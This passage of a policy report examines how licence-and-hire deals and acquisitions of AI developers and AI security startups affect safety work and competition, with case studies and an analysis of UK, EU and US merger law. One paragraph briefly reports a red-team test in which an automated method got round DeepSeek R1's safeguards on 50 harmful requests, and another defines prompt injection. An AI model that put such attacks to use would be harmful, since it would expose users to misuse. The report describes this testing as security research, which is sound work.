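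The board kept its legal power to choose the chief executive, but after Microsoft's offer, standing by its decision would have meant losing almost all of the company's staff. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's existing technology and was supplying OpenAI's computing power, so hiring the staff would have given it everything a buyer gets in a licence-and-hire deal.

The offer may not have been decisive. Many employees were loyal to Altman and stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Without the offer, they could still have threatened to start a new company or join other developers, but less convincingly, because a new company would have needed months to find money and chips and would have had no right to use OpenAI's models.

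The law firm WilmerHale investigated Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. As far as we know, then, Microsoft did not overrule a decision about safety. But an investor could also offer jobs to a company's staff after its board dismissed a chief executive for releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's trust, which can elect most of the company's directors, might face this problem too if Amazon or Google made such an offer to everyone at the company.

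OpenAI's safety programme changed a few months later. In July 2023 it had set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic to do similar work. No company had acquired OpenAI, so a safety programme can shrink without an acquisition. Some of the team's expertise moved to Anthropic, which was possible because OpenAI had a competitor that wanted it.

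### Inflection and Character.AI

In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to test models before release. After Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff in March 2024, what was left of the company signed another set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each signatory promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. By late 2025, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a framework, and Inflection was not among them.

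This is less alarming than it sounds, because Inflection was no longer trying to compete at the frontier, and Microsoft, which had hired its former staff, published a framework in February 2025. It's hard to identify any safety research that disappeared with the deal, since Inflection had published little of it. In August 2024, Inflection limited free use of its assistant, Pi, and let users export their conversations.

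Character.AI's history doesn't support the idea that startups are more careful than big tech. Google had reportedly refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. At Character.AI, the founders could offer a similar product to the public, including teenagers.

In February 2024, six months before the deal with Google, a 14-year-old Character.AI user in Florida died by suicide. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google that October, and other families sued later. Character.AI introduced tools for parents and a separate model for teenagers, then in November 2025 stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several of the cases.

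Character.AI's protections for children became stricter after the deal, but lawsuits and pressure from regulators explain this better than the deal does. The same pressure would have existed if the company had stayed fully independent. The deal might have affected whether victims could get compensation, because a licence-and-hire deal can leave legal claims with the original company, which has much less money than the buyer. In this case, the families also sued Google, which took part in the settlement.

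### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company planned to build only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to develop safety and capability together without having to sell anything first. A startup with such an unusual plan could add more variety to the field than another chatbot company.

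Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. When Sutskever refused, Meta hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever replaced him. SSI lost one of its founders but kept its research leader and its independence. Few startups could do the same, because few have a founder who can raise billions of dollars without a product.

On July 27, 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership in which Nvidia would make a large investment. The companies did not disclose the amount, but Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*, puts it at $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, gives SSI's valuation as $32 billion. If Nvidia bought new shares at that valuation, it would own about 13.5 percent of the company (5/37). A higher valuation would make the stake smaller.

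SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, and wrote in its announcement that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". Nvidia may therefore have kept an unusual laboratory independent for longer. But SSI will eventually need to pay for a much larger operation, which could make commercial pressure harder to avoid. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), some of SSI's investors, who also include Alphabet, were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

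By August 26, 2026, SSI had not published any research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that SSI's website contained little besides a short mission statement and a link to its job openings. One of SSI's investors expected the company to release its first model within days. The model was rumoured to be able to keep learning after training, and Globes thought it far from certain that SSI had made it safer.

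While SSI keeps its methods secret, other developers can't use them and outsiders can't check whether they work. In the first probability example, SSI might be a fourth group whose results nobody sees. It could still prove very valuable if it publishes a new safety method or shares one with other developers. If Meta had bought SSI in 2025, the sale might have ended that possibility before anyone knew whether SSI's plan was any good.

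### Who buys the companies that test AI?

Some startups sell tools for red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A common test is for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI will read. A model developer that buys such a startup might stop supporting tests of its rivals' models, or test its own models less rigorously.

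Buyers have taken over the whole company or the team in many of these startups since 2024. Six examples are below.

| Startup | Buyer | Announced | Buyer's main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Network equipment and security |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Security |
| Humanloop (staff only) | Anthropic | August 2025 | Frontier AI |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | Application delivery and security |
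| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | Security |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Frontier AI |

None of these buyers is a big tech company. Four of them sell security products to businesses that use models from many developers, so they have a good commercial reason to keep testing all of those models.

The available evidence suggests that AI security startups have kept publishing tests of AI models after agreeing to be bought. In January 2025, a few months after Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, researchers from that team and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method to get around its safeguards. R1 complied with all 50, while OpenAI's o1-preview blocked most of the attacks. In October 2025, the month after Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, Lakera helped publish a security test covering 31 models, which it had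 worked on with the UK AI Security Institute. Since buying CalypsoAI, F5 has continued to publish the startup's rankings of how well models resist attacks.

The conflict of interest is more obvious at Promptfoo, whose software lets developers run the same tests on models from different companies and compare the results. Announcing the purchase, OpenAI (2026) said it planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business AI agents, and to continue the free open-source version. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reports that the price was undisclosed. Promptfoo had only 23 employees, but its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used its software and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies relied on it.

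Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting many different models, and OpenAI has so far kept that promise in at least one important case. In November 2026, *Anthropic*, a page in Promptfoo's user guide, listed Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, then Anthropic's newest models. Promptfoo also remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code, so somebody else could restore support for Claude if OpenAI dropped it. The tests run on the user's own computer, so OpenAI shouldn't automatically see what its competitors are testing.

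Besides being able to test models, an independent testing company has to control what it works on and what it publishes. OpenAI now decides which new attacks the team works on first and whether it publishes results that would embarrass OpenAI. Outsiders would find it hard to notice if the team's priorities slowly got worse or it gradually published fewer of those results. Anyone who copied the code would also need people to maintain it, and the people who know it best work for OpenAI.

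Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, which made software for evaluating AI applications, but didn't buy the company or its technology. Humanloop closed its service the next month, and its customers had to find another tool. Promptfoo's users have been better off because OpenAI bought the product as well as hiring the team.

These purchases probably matter less for catastrophic risks than for everyday security. Most of the startups test whether a company's chatbot leaks data or obeys an attacker, rather than whether a new frontier model could help make a weapon or escape control. METR, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, do more of the second kind of testing. A developer can't buy either of them as it would a startup, though it could hire their staff or refuse them early access to its models.

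### Do independent developers score better on safety?

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine developers in six areas. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts read the evidence and gave the grades, on the American scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The two areas included here are governance, which covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers, and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

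| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Independence doesn't seem to make a developer careful by itself. The two highest-scoring developers have no parent company and average 2.47, compared with 1.67 for Google DeepMind and Meta. But Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral don't belong to a larger technology company either, and including them lowers the independent average to 1.32, below that of big tech. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and that probably explains more of Anthropic's score than its ownership does.

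Google DeepMind has the same grades as OpenAI for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and slightly lower grades in the other three areas. This is consistent with its history under Google, where its technical work continued but it didn't get independent oversight. The grades can't confirm this, though, because we don't know how an independent DeepMind would have scored.

xAI offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and its overall grade fell from a D in the winter 2025 edition to an F. It also didn't answer the index's survey, for the first time since the survey began. However, Elon Musk controlled both companies before the purchase, so the deal changed less than a sale to an outsider would have. A single fall in a company's grade could also have many other causes.

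Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Apple, four of the six big tech companies, don't appear in the index. The first three made some of the main licence-and-hire deals, so the index can't show how safety practices changed for the people who moved from Inflection, Adept, Groq or Poolside.

The scores have other weaknesses:

- The experts relied mainly on public information, so they couldn't easily distinguish a developer with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices secret.
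- The institute could not check the companies' own claims, and only five of the nine answered its survey.
- Each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence within an area.
- One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The institute organized that statement, so the scores partly measure agreement with its own views.

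These weaknesses matter more for small differences, such as the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, than for the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. The index also scores each company separately and doesn't measure whether their safety methods differ.

Changes over time are a little more informative. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, so big tech ownership can't be the main reason, and competition is a more likely one.

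Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of what happens to safety work after an acquisition. The closest research measures whether employees stay and whether buyers build on a startup's patents. Neither measure would show whether safety researchers who stayed had been moved to other work, such as advertising. Researchers could learn more by comparing the safety papers, team sizes and computing budgets of acquired AI companies with those of similar companies that stayed independent. Papers are easy to count, but companies rarely disclose how many people work on safety or how much computing power they get.

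## Can existing merger law reach these deals?

Competition authorities in Britain, Germany and the European Union concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, even though Microsoft hadn't bought the company. Only the British authority could rule on the deal's effects, and it cleared the deal. US law is less settled. Companies have to report a deal only if the buyer acquires shares or assets, and it is unclear whether a team of engineers counts as an asset. Even where merger law covers a deal to license a startup's technology and hire its staff, the government has to show that the startup would have mattered to competition.

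### Why a team can count as a business

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that brings two "enterprises" under common ownership or control. An enterprise means all or part of the activities of a business, so a buyer can acquire one without acquiring a company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) relies on the UK Supreme Court's 2015 distinction between an enterprise and "bare assets", which are equipment or staff the buyer could have found separately on the open market. A buyer acquires an enterprise if the people and assets give it something more because they had already been working together.

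Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people. It said that each Inflection employee had decided individually whether to accept an offer, and that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. It also said that the licence was meant to prevent lawsuits, and that Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and could do what it liked with its technology.

The CMA replied that the team and its know-how would have been enough on their own. AI products soon go out of date unless skilled people keep improving them, so the development team is the core of the business. Inflection's team arrived with established projects and ways of working, and could immediately continue its work on consumer AI at Microsoft. Microsoft couldn't have got that by hiring the same number of engineers from different places.

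The contracts didn't look like ordinary recruitment either. Before making the job offers, Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It also agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for technical support, which suggests Inflection would have struggled to run its technology without them.

The CMA also needed a connection to the UK. Inflection had too little UK revenue, so the CMA used its "share of supply" test, which requires that the two businesses together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK and that the deal add to that share. The CMA counted visits to 14 chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had at most 5 percent of visits, while ChatGPT had between 60 and 70 percent. The CMA got above 25 percent by counting ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's, because it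 considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI allowed Microsoft to influence OpenAI's policy.

So the CMA's power to review this deal depended partly on an earlier one. The CMA has wide discretion over what to measure and might have found another way to reach the 25 percent threshold. But it would have had more trouble with Amazon's deal with Adept, because Adept had no public product and therefore no obvious share to add.

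### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA found no realistic prospect that Microsoft's deal with Inflection would substantially lessen competition in consumer chatbots or in the models behind them. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was the tenth largest of 14 and much smaller than the ninth. Many of its competitors grew in early 2024, but Pi's share of visits did not. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection and gave no sign that Microsoft was reacting to its plans.

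Inflection saw emotional intelligence as the main advantage of its chatbot, Pi. Almost none of the competitors the CMA asked could say how good Pi was at this, partly because there was no objective way to measure it. Many thought other chatbots had similar abilities. One potential business customer could not identify anything that made Inflection stand out.

The CMA compared the deal with the competition that existed beforehand, because nobody had proposed a different counterfactual. It did not rely on the argument that Inflection was about to fail. It also considered whether Inflection could have become a stronger competitor. Its guidelines didn't require it to show that Inflection's new products would probably have succeeded, but it still concluded that Inflection was no better at innovation than its competitors and was unlikely to put much pressure on Microsoft.

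This is fairly good evidence that the deal removed little competition. The CMA had access to internal documents from both companies and asked competitors for their views. But the published decision leaves out much of the evidence about Inflection's difficulties, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning. Between late 2022 and mid-2023, one company, whose name the CMA redacted, had occasionally described Inflection as a potential competitor in developing AGI, though its later documents mostly emphasized how different the two companies were.

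Minority stakes have been harder for the CMA to reach. It can review a stake or partnership that gives the investor "material influence" over a developer's policy. In May 2024 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not qualify (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024). The law firm Weil writes that the CMA also found no material influence in Google's partnership with Anthropic, mainly because the agreements on computing power and distribution were not exclusive. Google has since pledged far more money to Anthropic, so the CMA might reach a different conclusion today.

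### Too few users for Germany, too little revenue for the EU

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, also examined the contracts between Microsoft, Inflection and Inflection's shareholders. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the deal as a de facto takeover. German merger law can cover purchases of startups with little revenue if the buyer pays more than €400 million and the startup has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft had paid enough, but too few people in Germany used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, so the authority dropped the case.

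The European Commission (2024) found that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and AI models. It regarded the deal as a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger. But the deal fell below the EU's thresholds, so the Commission could review it only if member states asked it to. It invited them to do so, and seven did.

Illumina, an American genetic analysis company, agreed to buy Grail, an American company developing blood tests for cancer. Grail had no revenue anywhere in the world, so the deal fell below every European threshold for merger review. France and five other countries still asked the European Commission to review it, at the Commission's invitation. On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in the case that such requests were sometimes invalid.

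The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country can't refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law, according to the court's summary, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). The court reasoned that companies must be able to easily tell whether an authority will examine their deal, and which one. All seven countries then withdrew their requests about Inflection, and on September 18 the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

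The court's concern is reasonable, because a company that checks every published threshold should be able to rely on the result. Critics had called the Commission's use of these referrals regulatory over-reach, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). The Commission replied that it needed the referrals to catch killer acquisitions.

Revenue is a poor guide to a startup's importance. The Dutch authority (ACM) was worried that Microsoft was eliminating an innovative newcomer. Its *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* explains that after the ruling the ACM could not find out whether this was true. The ACM is asking for the power to call in smaller deals.

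Countries that can review a small deal themselves can still refer it to the Commission. WilmerHale notes that in August 2025 the outgoing head of the Commission's antitrust department was reportedly encouraging them to refer acqui-hires. In Europe, then, the main obstacle is the thresholds, because an AI company may be very important worldwide and still have few users or little revenue in any one country.

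### What companies have to report in the United States

The reporting rule in the US Code's *Title 15* applies to a company that acquires another's "voting securities or assets". In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson similarly said that the law applies to purchases of "assets or stock", according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*. He didn't think a single rule could determine when an acqui-hire counts as such a purchase.

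FTC staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence doesn't count as an asset when deciding whether a deal must be reported. In one informal opinion, from when the reporting threshold was still $15 million, a company planned to pay $15.12 million for some stock and the rights to an anxiety drug. Its managers estimated that between $0.5 million and $2.25 million of this was for non-exclusive patent licences. Subtracting the licences left at most $14.62 million, below the threshold, and the staff agreed that the company didn't have to report the deal.

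The same subtraction has a much larger effect on a licence-and-hire deal. If a big tech company paid a startup $1 billion for a non-exclusive licence and $50 million for computers, only the $50 million would count, well below the current threshold of $133.9 million. Informal opinions aren't binding on the FTC, but companies have relied on this one in their planning for many years.

By contrast, the FTC said that an exclusive licence is "substantively the same as buying the patent" when it adopted a rule for drug patents (Federal Register, 2013). Under that rule, exclusivity doesn't depend only on the contract's wording. A licence can count as exclusive even if the seller keeps the right to help market the drug, or to manufacture it for the buyer, as long as only the buyer can use the patent commercially.

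The FTC could make a similar argument about AI deals. If a startup has lost the people who could improve its technology, its right to license that technology to others may be worth very little, which would make the buyer's licence almost exclusive in practice. But the drug rule depends on who has the right to use the patent, and in a licence-and-hire deal the startup keeps that right. Groq still sells computing services based on its own chips, so the argument would be weak in its case.

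The FTC could also use its rule against structuring a deal to avoid the reporting requirement. When a company does this, the authorities can ignore the structure and look at what the deal does. Ferguson said in January that the FTC was starting to examine acqui-hires to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In March the FTC's top antitrust official went further, saying that reverse acqui-hires appeared to be designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

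That would be hard to prove, because buyers usually have other reasons for the structure. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot or for Pi's users, so buying all of Inflection made no sense. The FTC would also have to show that the deal was, in substance, a purchase of shares or assets, because otherwise there was no reporting requirement to avoid.

### The investigation of Nvidia and Groq

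The Department of Justice is investigating whether Nvidia deliberately structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, summarizes a New York Times report on the inquiry from September 2026. The department opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. As of September, it had not publicly accused Nvidia of breaking the law. Nvidia's spokesperson called Groq's story an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers.

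If the department finds wrongdoing, it could seek fines, but it is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. The fines would be small for a company like Nvidia. The HSR Act set a maximum of $10,000 for each day of a violation, and the government has since raised that for inflation. Even at ten times that rate, a year-long violation would cost $36.5 million, or about 0.2 percent of the $17 billion in Nvidia's accounts. A buyer that expected merger review to delay or block a deal might be willing to pay that. A court can also order the companies to file the missing report and impose other remedies, which could deter buyers more than the fines do.

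The government can challenge the deal without proving that it had to be reported. The HSR Act doesn't prevent an agency from suing later if it took no action when a deal was made. The agency could sue under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

Stanciuc thinks this would be difficult because antitrust law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. That describes European merger law better than Section 7, which covers the purchase of "any part" of another company's assets. The harder problem is that Groq never owned its engineers, so it is unclear how Nvidia could have acquired them from Groq.

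The government has arguments too. When the FTC adopted its drug patent rule, it said that "asset" has a much broader meaning in other contexts. Nvidia's accounts, which treat the deal as the acquisition of a business, might also help a little. The government could also use the Sherman Act, which doesn't require an acquisition. But to show illegal monopolization, it would have to prove that Nvidia has monopoly power and that the deal helped maintain it.

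### Proving that a startup would have mattered

The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief legal officers, published *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* in September 2026. The article describes several Supreme Court cases that support using Section 7 against threats that have not yet materialized. In *Brown Shoe*, the Court said Congress was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties". In *Philadelphia National Bank*, it described merger analysis as a prediction of future competitive conditions.

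A company's current market share can misstate how strongly it will compete in future. In *General Dynamics*, a coal producer had a large share of past production but had used up or already committed most of its reserves. The Supreme Court allowed the merger because the producer would not be much of a competitor in future. A startup could be the reverse, with few sales today but the staff and technology to become a strong competitor.

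Illumina's purchase of Grail is the article's most relevant example. In 2023 a US appeals court accepted that there was a market for the research, development and sale of cancer tests like Grail's, although only one company had begun to sell one. So competition between products that don't exist yet can count under Section 7. But the FTC was worried that Illumina would put Grail's competitors, which needed its gene-sequencing machines, at a disadvantage. The case doesn't show that a court would block a deal because the startup itself might have become the buyer's competitor.

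The main difficulty is deciding how likely a startup must be to become a serious competitor before the government can block a deal. Suppose a dominant company makes deals with ten startups, each of which had a 20 percent chance of becoming a serious competitor. On average, the deals would remove two competitors. If the courts required proof that each startup would probably have succeeded, the government would lose all ten cases. If a 20 percent chance were enough, it could stop all ten deals, although about eight of the startups would never have become serious competitors.

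The article suggests looking at a startup's valuation, funding, technical ability and product plans, and at how customers and the companies themselves saw its prospects. A court could also consider whether the startup still had what it needed to pursue those plans after the deal.

Groq would be an easier case than Inflection on these criteria. It sold a working alternative to a dominant company's products, and its valuation fell by about half after the deal. Nvidia could reply that Groq is still operating and has raised more money. The CMA's findings suggest that a US case about Inflection would probably have failed, even if a court had agreed that hiring the team was an acquisition.

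### What happened when the FTC sued Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC didn't try to stop either purchase at the time, but it sued in December 2020, as did 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. They accused Meta of buying emerging competitors to protect a monopoly in personal social networking.

The FTC had unusually direct evidence of motive. It quoted an email in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "what we're really buying is time" before anyone could catch up. After the Instagram deal, he told a colleague that startups can often be acquired. Few cases about AI deals are likely to have such direct evidence.

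The FTC still lost in November 2025, when a federal judge rejected its definition of the market, finding that the services offered by Meta, TikTok and YouTube had become more alike over time. The FTC had sued under the Sherman Act and had to show that Meta still had a monopoly, and the judge concluded that it hadn't. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The states' case had already failed because the courts decided that the states had waited too long to sue.

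The ruling doesn't show that the purchases were harmless. As the attorneys general point out in their article, we can't infer from TikTok's later success what was likely in 2012, or what Instagram would have become on its own. A Section 7 case would focus more on what was likely at the time of the deal, but the government would still have to explain why a court should intervene in a market that had since changed.

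This problem is worse in AI because a lawsuit over a deal could easily outlast the products involved. The FTC's case took almost five years to reach a verdict, and five years ago ChatGPT didn't exist.

The damage would also be harder to repair. Instagram is still a separate app, so a court could consider ordering Meta to sell it, but a court can't order engineers to go back to Groq or Inflection. It could cancel contracts that prevent them from leaving the buyer, or make the buyer license technology to competitors. Neither would bring the original team back together, so if the government wants to prevent that loss, it has to act before the team moves.

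### Has an authority considered safety?

In the Inflection case, the CMA mentioned safety but didn't treat it as a separate reason for concern. It listed safety, response time and efficient use of computing power among the ways to compare AI models. Some competitors told it they considered safety when developing their products. The CMA examined the loss of competition in chatbots and AI models generally, but not whether the deal would make Microsoft less careful. The German, Dutch and EU authorities' statements about the deal don't mention safety.

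Inflection would have been a poor test case for competition on safety, since it had published little safety research and many competitors hardly knew its products. But the CMA could still consider safety when it reviews a merger, because it can object to mergers that reduce quality or innovation as well as those that raise prices. An unreliable or easily misused model could count as a lower-quality product.

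Suppose two developers often compete for the same banks, and their sales records show that banks switch from one to the other after a security failure. A merger would remove a reason to prevent such failures, and an authority could prove this with ordinary business documents. A similar case about biological weapons or loss of control would be much harder to build, because customers rarely switch developers over those risks.

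A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence would be especially hard to protect. It had no product or published research in August 2026, so a buyer would probably have escaped review under both the German test and the share of supply test that the CMA applied to Inflection. In the United States, a buyer would have to report a full purchase at a price near the company's $32 billion valuation, because the main threshold depends on the price. But to block the purchase, the government would have to persuade a court that there is a market for research into safe AI, that the buyer competes in it, and that a company whose methods no outsider has seen would probably have been an important competitor.

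## Which merger-review reforms have been proposed, and what would they change?

The largest recent reform is the set of merger guidelines that the European Commission adopted on December 7, 2026. From January 2027, they will change how the Commission judges purchases of startups. They don't widen the range of deals it can examine, so they wouldn't have let it rule on Microsoft's deal with Inflection. In the United States, officials and senators have criticized licence-and-hire deals, but companies still have no clear duty to report them.

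### Reporting licence-and-hire deals in the United States

In February 2026, a group of senators urged the FTC and the Department of Justice to scrutinize these deals and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. They described Meta's deal with Scale, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq as de facto mergers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They wanted stricter enforcement of current law rather than a new law, and pointed to an existing rule that lets the agencies ignore a deal structure whose purpose is to avoid reporting.

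FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex in June that the agency was "actively studying whether the tools we have are sufficient". The agency had become better at finding out about acqui-hires before they closed, and had included questions about them in its request for public comment on the reporting process. Ferguson also told companies that they no longer needed clever deal structures, because they would get "a fair shake" from the commission. That may persuade buyers who mainly worry about a slow review, but not those who want a startup's engineers without its other staff, contracts and legal disputes.

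The FTC last tried to improve reporting in February 2025, when it introduced a new form that required companies to provide much more information about their deals. Business groups sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the form down a year later. According to Mondaq's *Old HSR Form Returns as Fifth Circuit Rejects FTC's Bid* (2026), the court found that the FTC had not shown that the benefits would reasonably outweigh the costs. The FTC also couldn't name any illegal merger that the old form had missed.

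Companies have been able to use the old HSR form again since March 19, 2026, when an appeals court refused to keep the new one in force during the FTC's appeal. Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* (2026) adds that the FTC still accepted the new form from companies that preferred it. The new form could return if the FTC wins, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* (2026). Meanwhile, the agencies can ask for much of the information the new form required after a company files, through a voluntary request or a second request, as Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026) explains.

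Neither form helps with licence-and-hire deals, because companies don't file for them at all. The Texas ruling could make it harder for the FTC to extend the duty to report to them, because business groups might sue again and the FTC would again have to justify the cost.

The FTC would have a better case this time. Companies report roughly 2,000 deals in a typical year, so even ten large licence-and-hire deals would add very little work. The FTC could also point out that a form can't be used to detect an illegal deal that nobody reports. Its case would be stronger still if a court had found at least one of these deals illegal.

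The FTC could, for example, treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset if the buyer also hires at least half of the startup's technical staff within a year. Some buyers would then hire just under half, so the FTC would still need its rule against avoidance. Setting a minimum payment, such as the current reporting threshold, would exempt ordinary recruitment.

The main benefit of the waiting period would be to give the government time to decide whether to sue while the team still worked at the startup.

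### Reaching small deals in Europe and elsewhere

Austria, Germany, India and South Korea have adopted merger-review thresholds based on the price of a deal, because a startup can be worth billions before it has much revenue. Each also requires the startup to have substantial business in the country, since otherwise the country could review any large deal in the world. That condition ended Germany's review of the Inflection deal.

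Some EU countries, including Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Sweden, have instead given their authorities the call-in power that the Dutch authority wants. These powers have become more important since the Illumina ruling, because countries with them can still refer small deals to the European Commission.

In 2024, Italy used its call-in power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai to the European Commission. Run:ai is an Israeli startup whose software helps companies share AI chips between tasks. The Commission accepted the case and cleared the purchase that December, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. A country with a call-in power might have kept the Inflection case open in the same way.

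The drawback is that companies can't easily predict a call-in, an uncertainty that worried the EU's highest court. A fixed list of circumstances that justify a call-in and a short deadline would help.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires gatekeepers, the large platform companies designated under it, to tell the European Commission about planned mergers in the digital sector, whatever the size of the deal. This gives the Commission early warning but no new power to stop a deal. The requirement also doesn't cover Nvidia, because chips aren't among the platform services in the Act.

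Britain has made it easier to review deals by very large companies. Since January 2025, the CMA can examine a deal if one party supplies at least 33 percent of some product in the UK and has UK revenue above £350 million, provided the other party has a connection to the UK. The two companies don't have to supply the same thing. Under this test, the CMA could have reviewed the Inflection deal based on Microsoft's share of, say, desktop operating systems, without counting ChatGPT's users as Microsoft's.

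But the UK government has also been trying to reassure companies that want to invest. In January 2026 it consulted on making two of the CMA's other tests, share of supply and material influence, more predictable. Depending on the details, this could reduce the discretion the CMA needs to review minority stakes in AI developers.

### The EU's new guidelines

The new guidelines replace two sets from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers that companies notify from January 1, 2027. Reporters disagreed about whether the new guidelines are stricter. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) presents them as a relaxation. The Brussels Times published both *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) and *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) on the same day.

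Both descriptions are partly right, because the guidelines are meant to help smaller companies grow while making it harder for dominant ones to buy possible rivals. The legal test is still whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition (European Commission, 2026).

The European Commission aims to give innovative companies and their investors legal certainty, according to a quotation in Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026). It plans to do this through an "innovation shield", a safe harbour for purchases of small innovative companies. BCLP's *The Draft EU Merger Guidelines* explains that the Commission will in principle find no competitive harm of any kind in qualifying deals, allowing approval after the first phase of review.

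The conditions below are from the draft that the Commission published in April 2026, and the final ones may differ.

| Where the two companies overlap | Conditions for the shield |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, including in closely related markets and research | None |
| One company's research project and the other's existing business | Market share of no more than 40%, and at least three other firms with independent projects of similar potential |
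| Research projects at both companies | At least three other firms with independent projects of similar potential |
| General research capabilities | Combined share below 25% |

As an exception to the second row, a company that buys a startup with a research project can use the shield without meeting the conditions if it is neither the largest firm in the market nor a gatekeeper. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"* gives the example of the German software company SAP buying a cloud startup to compete better with Microsoft and Amazon.

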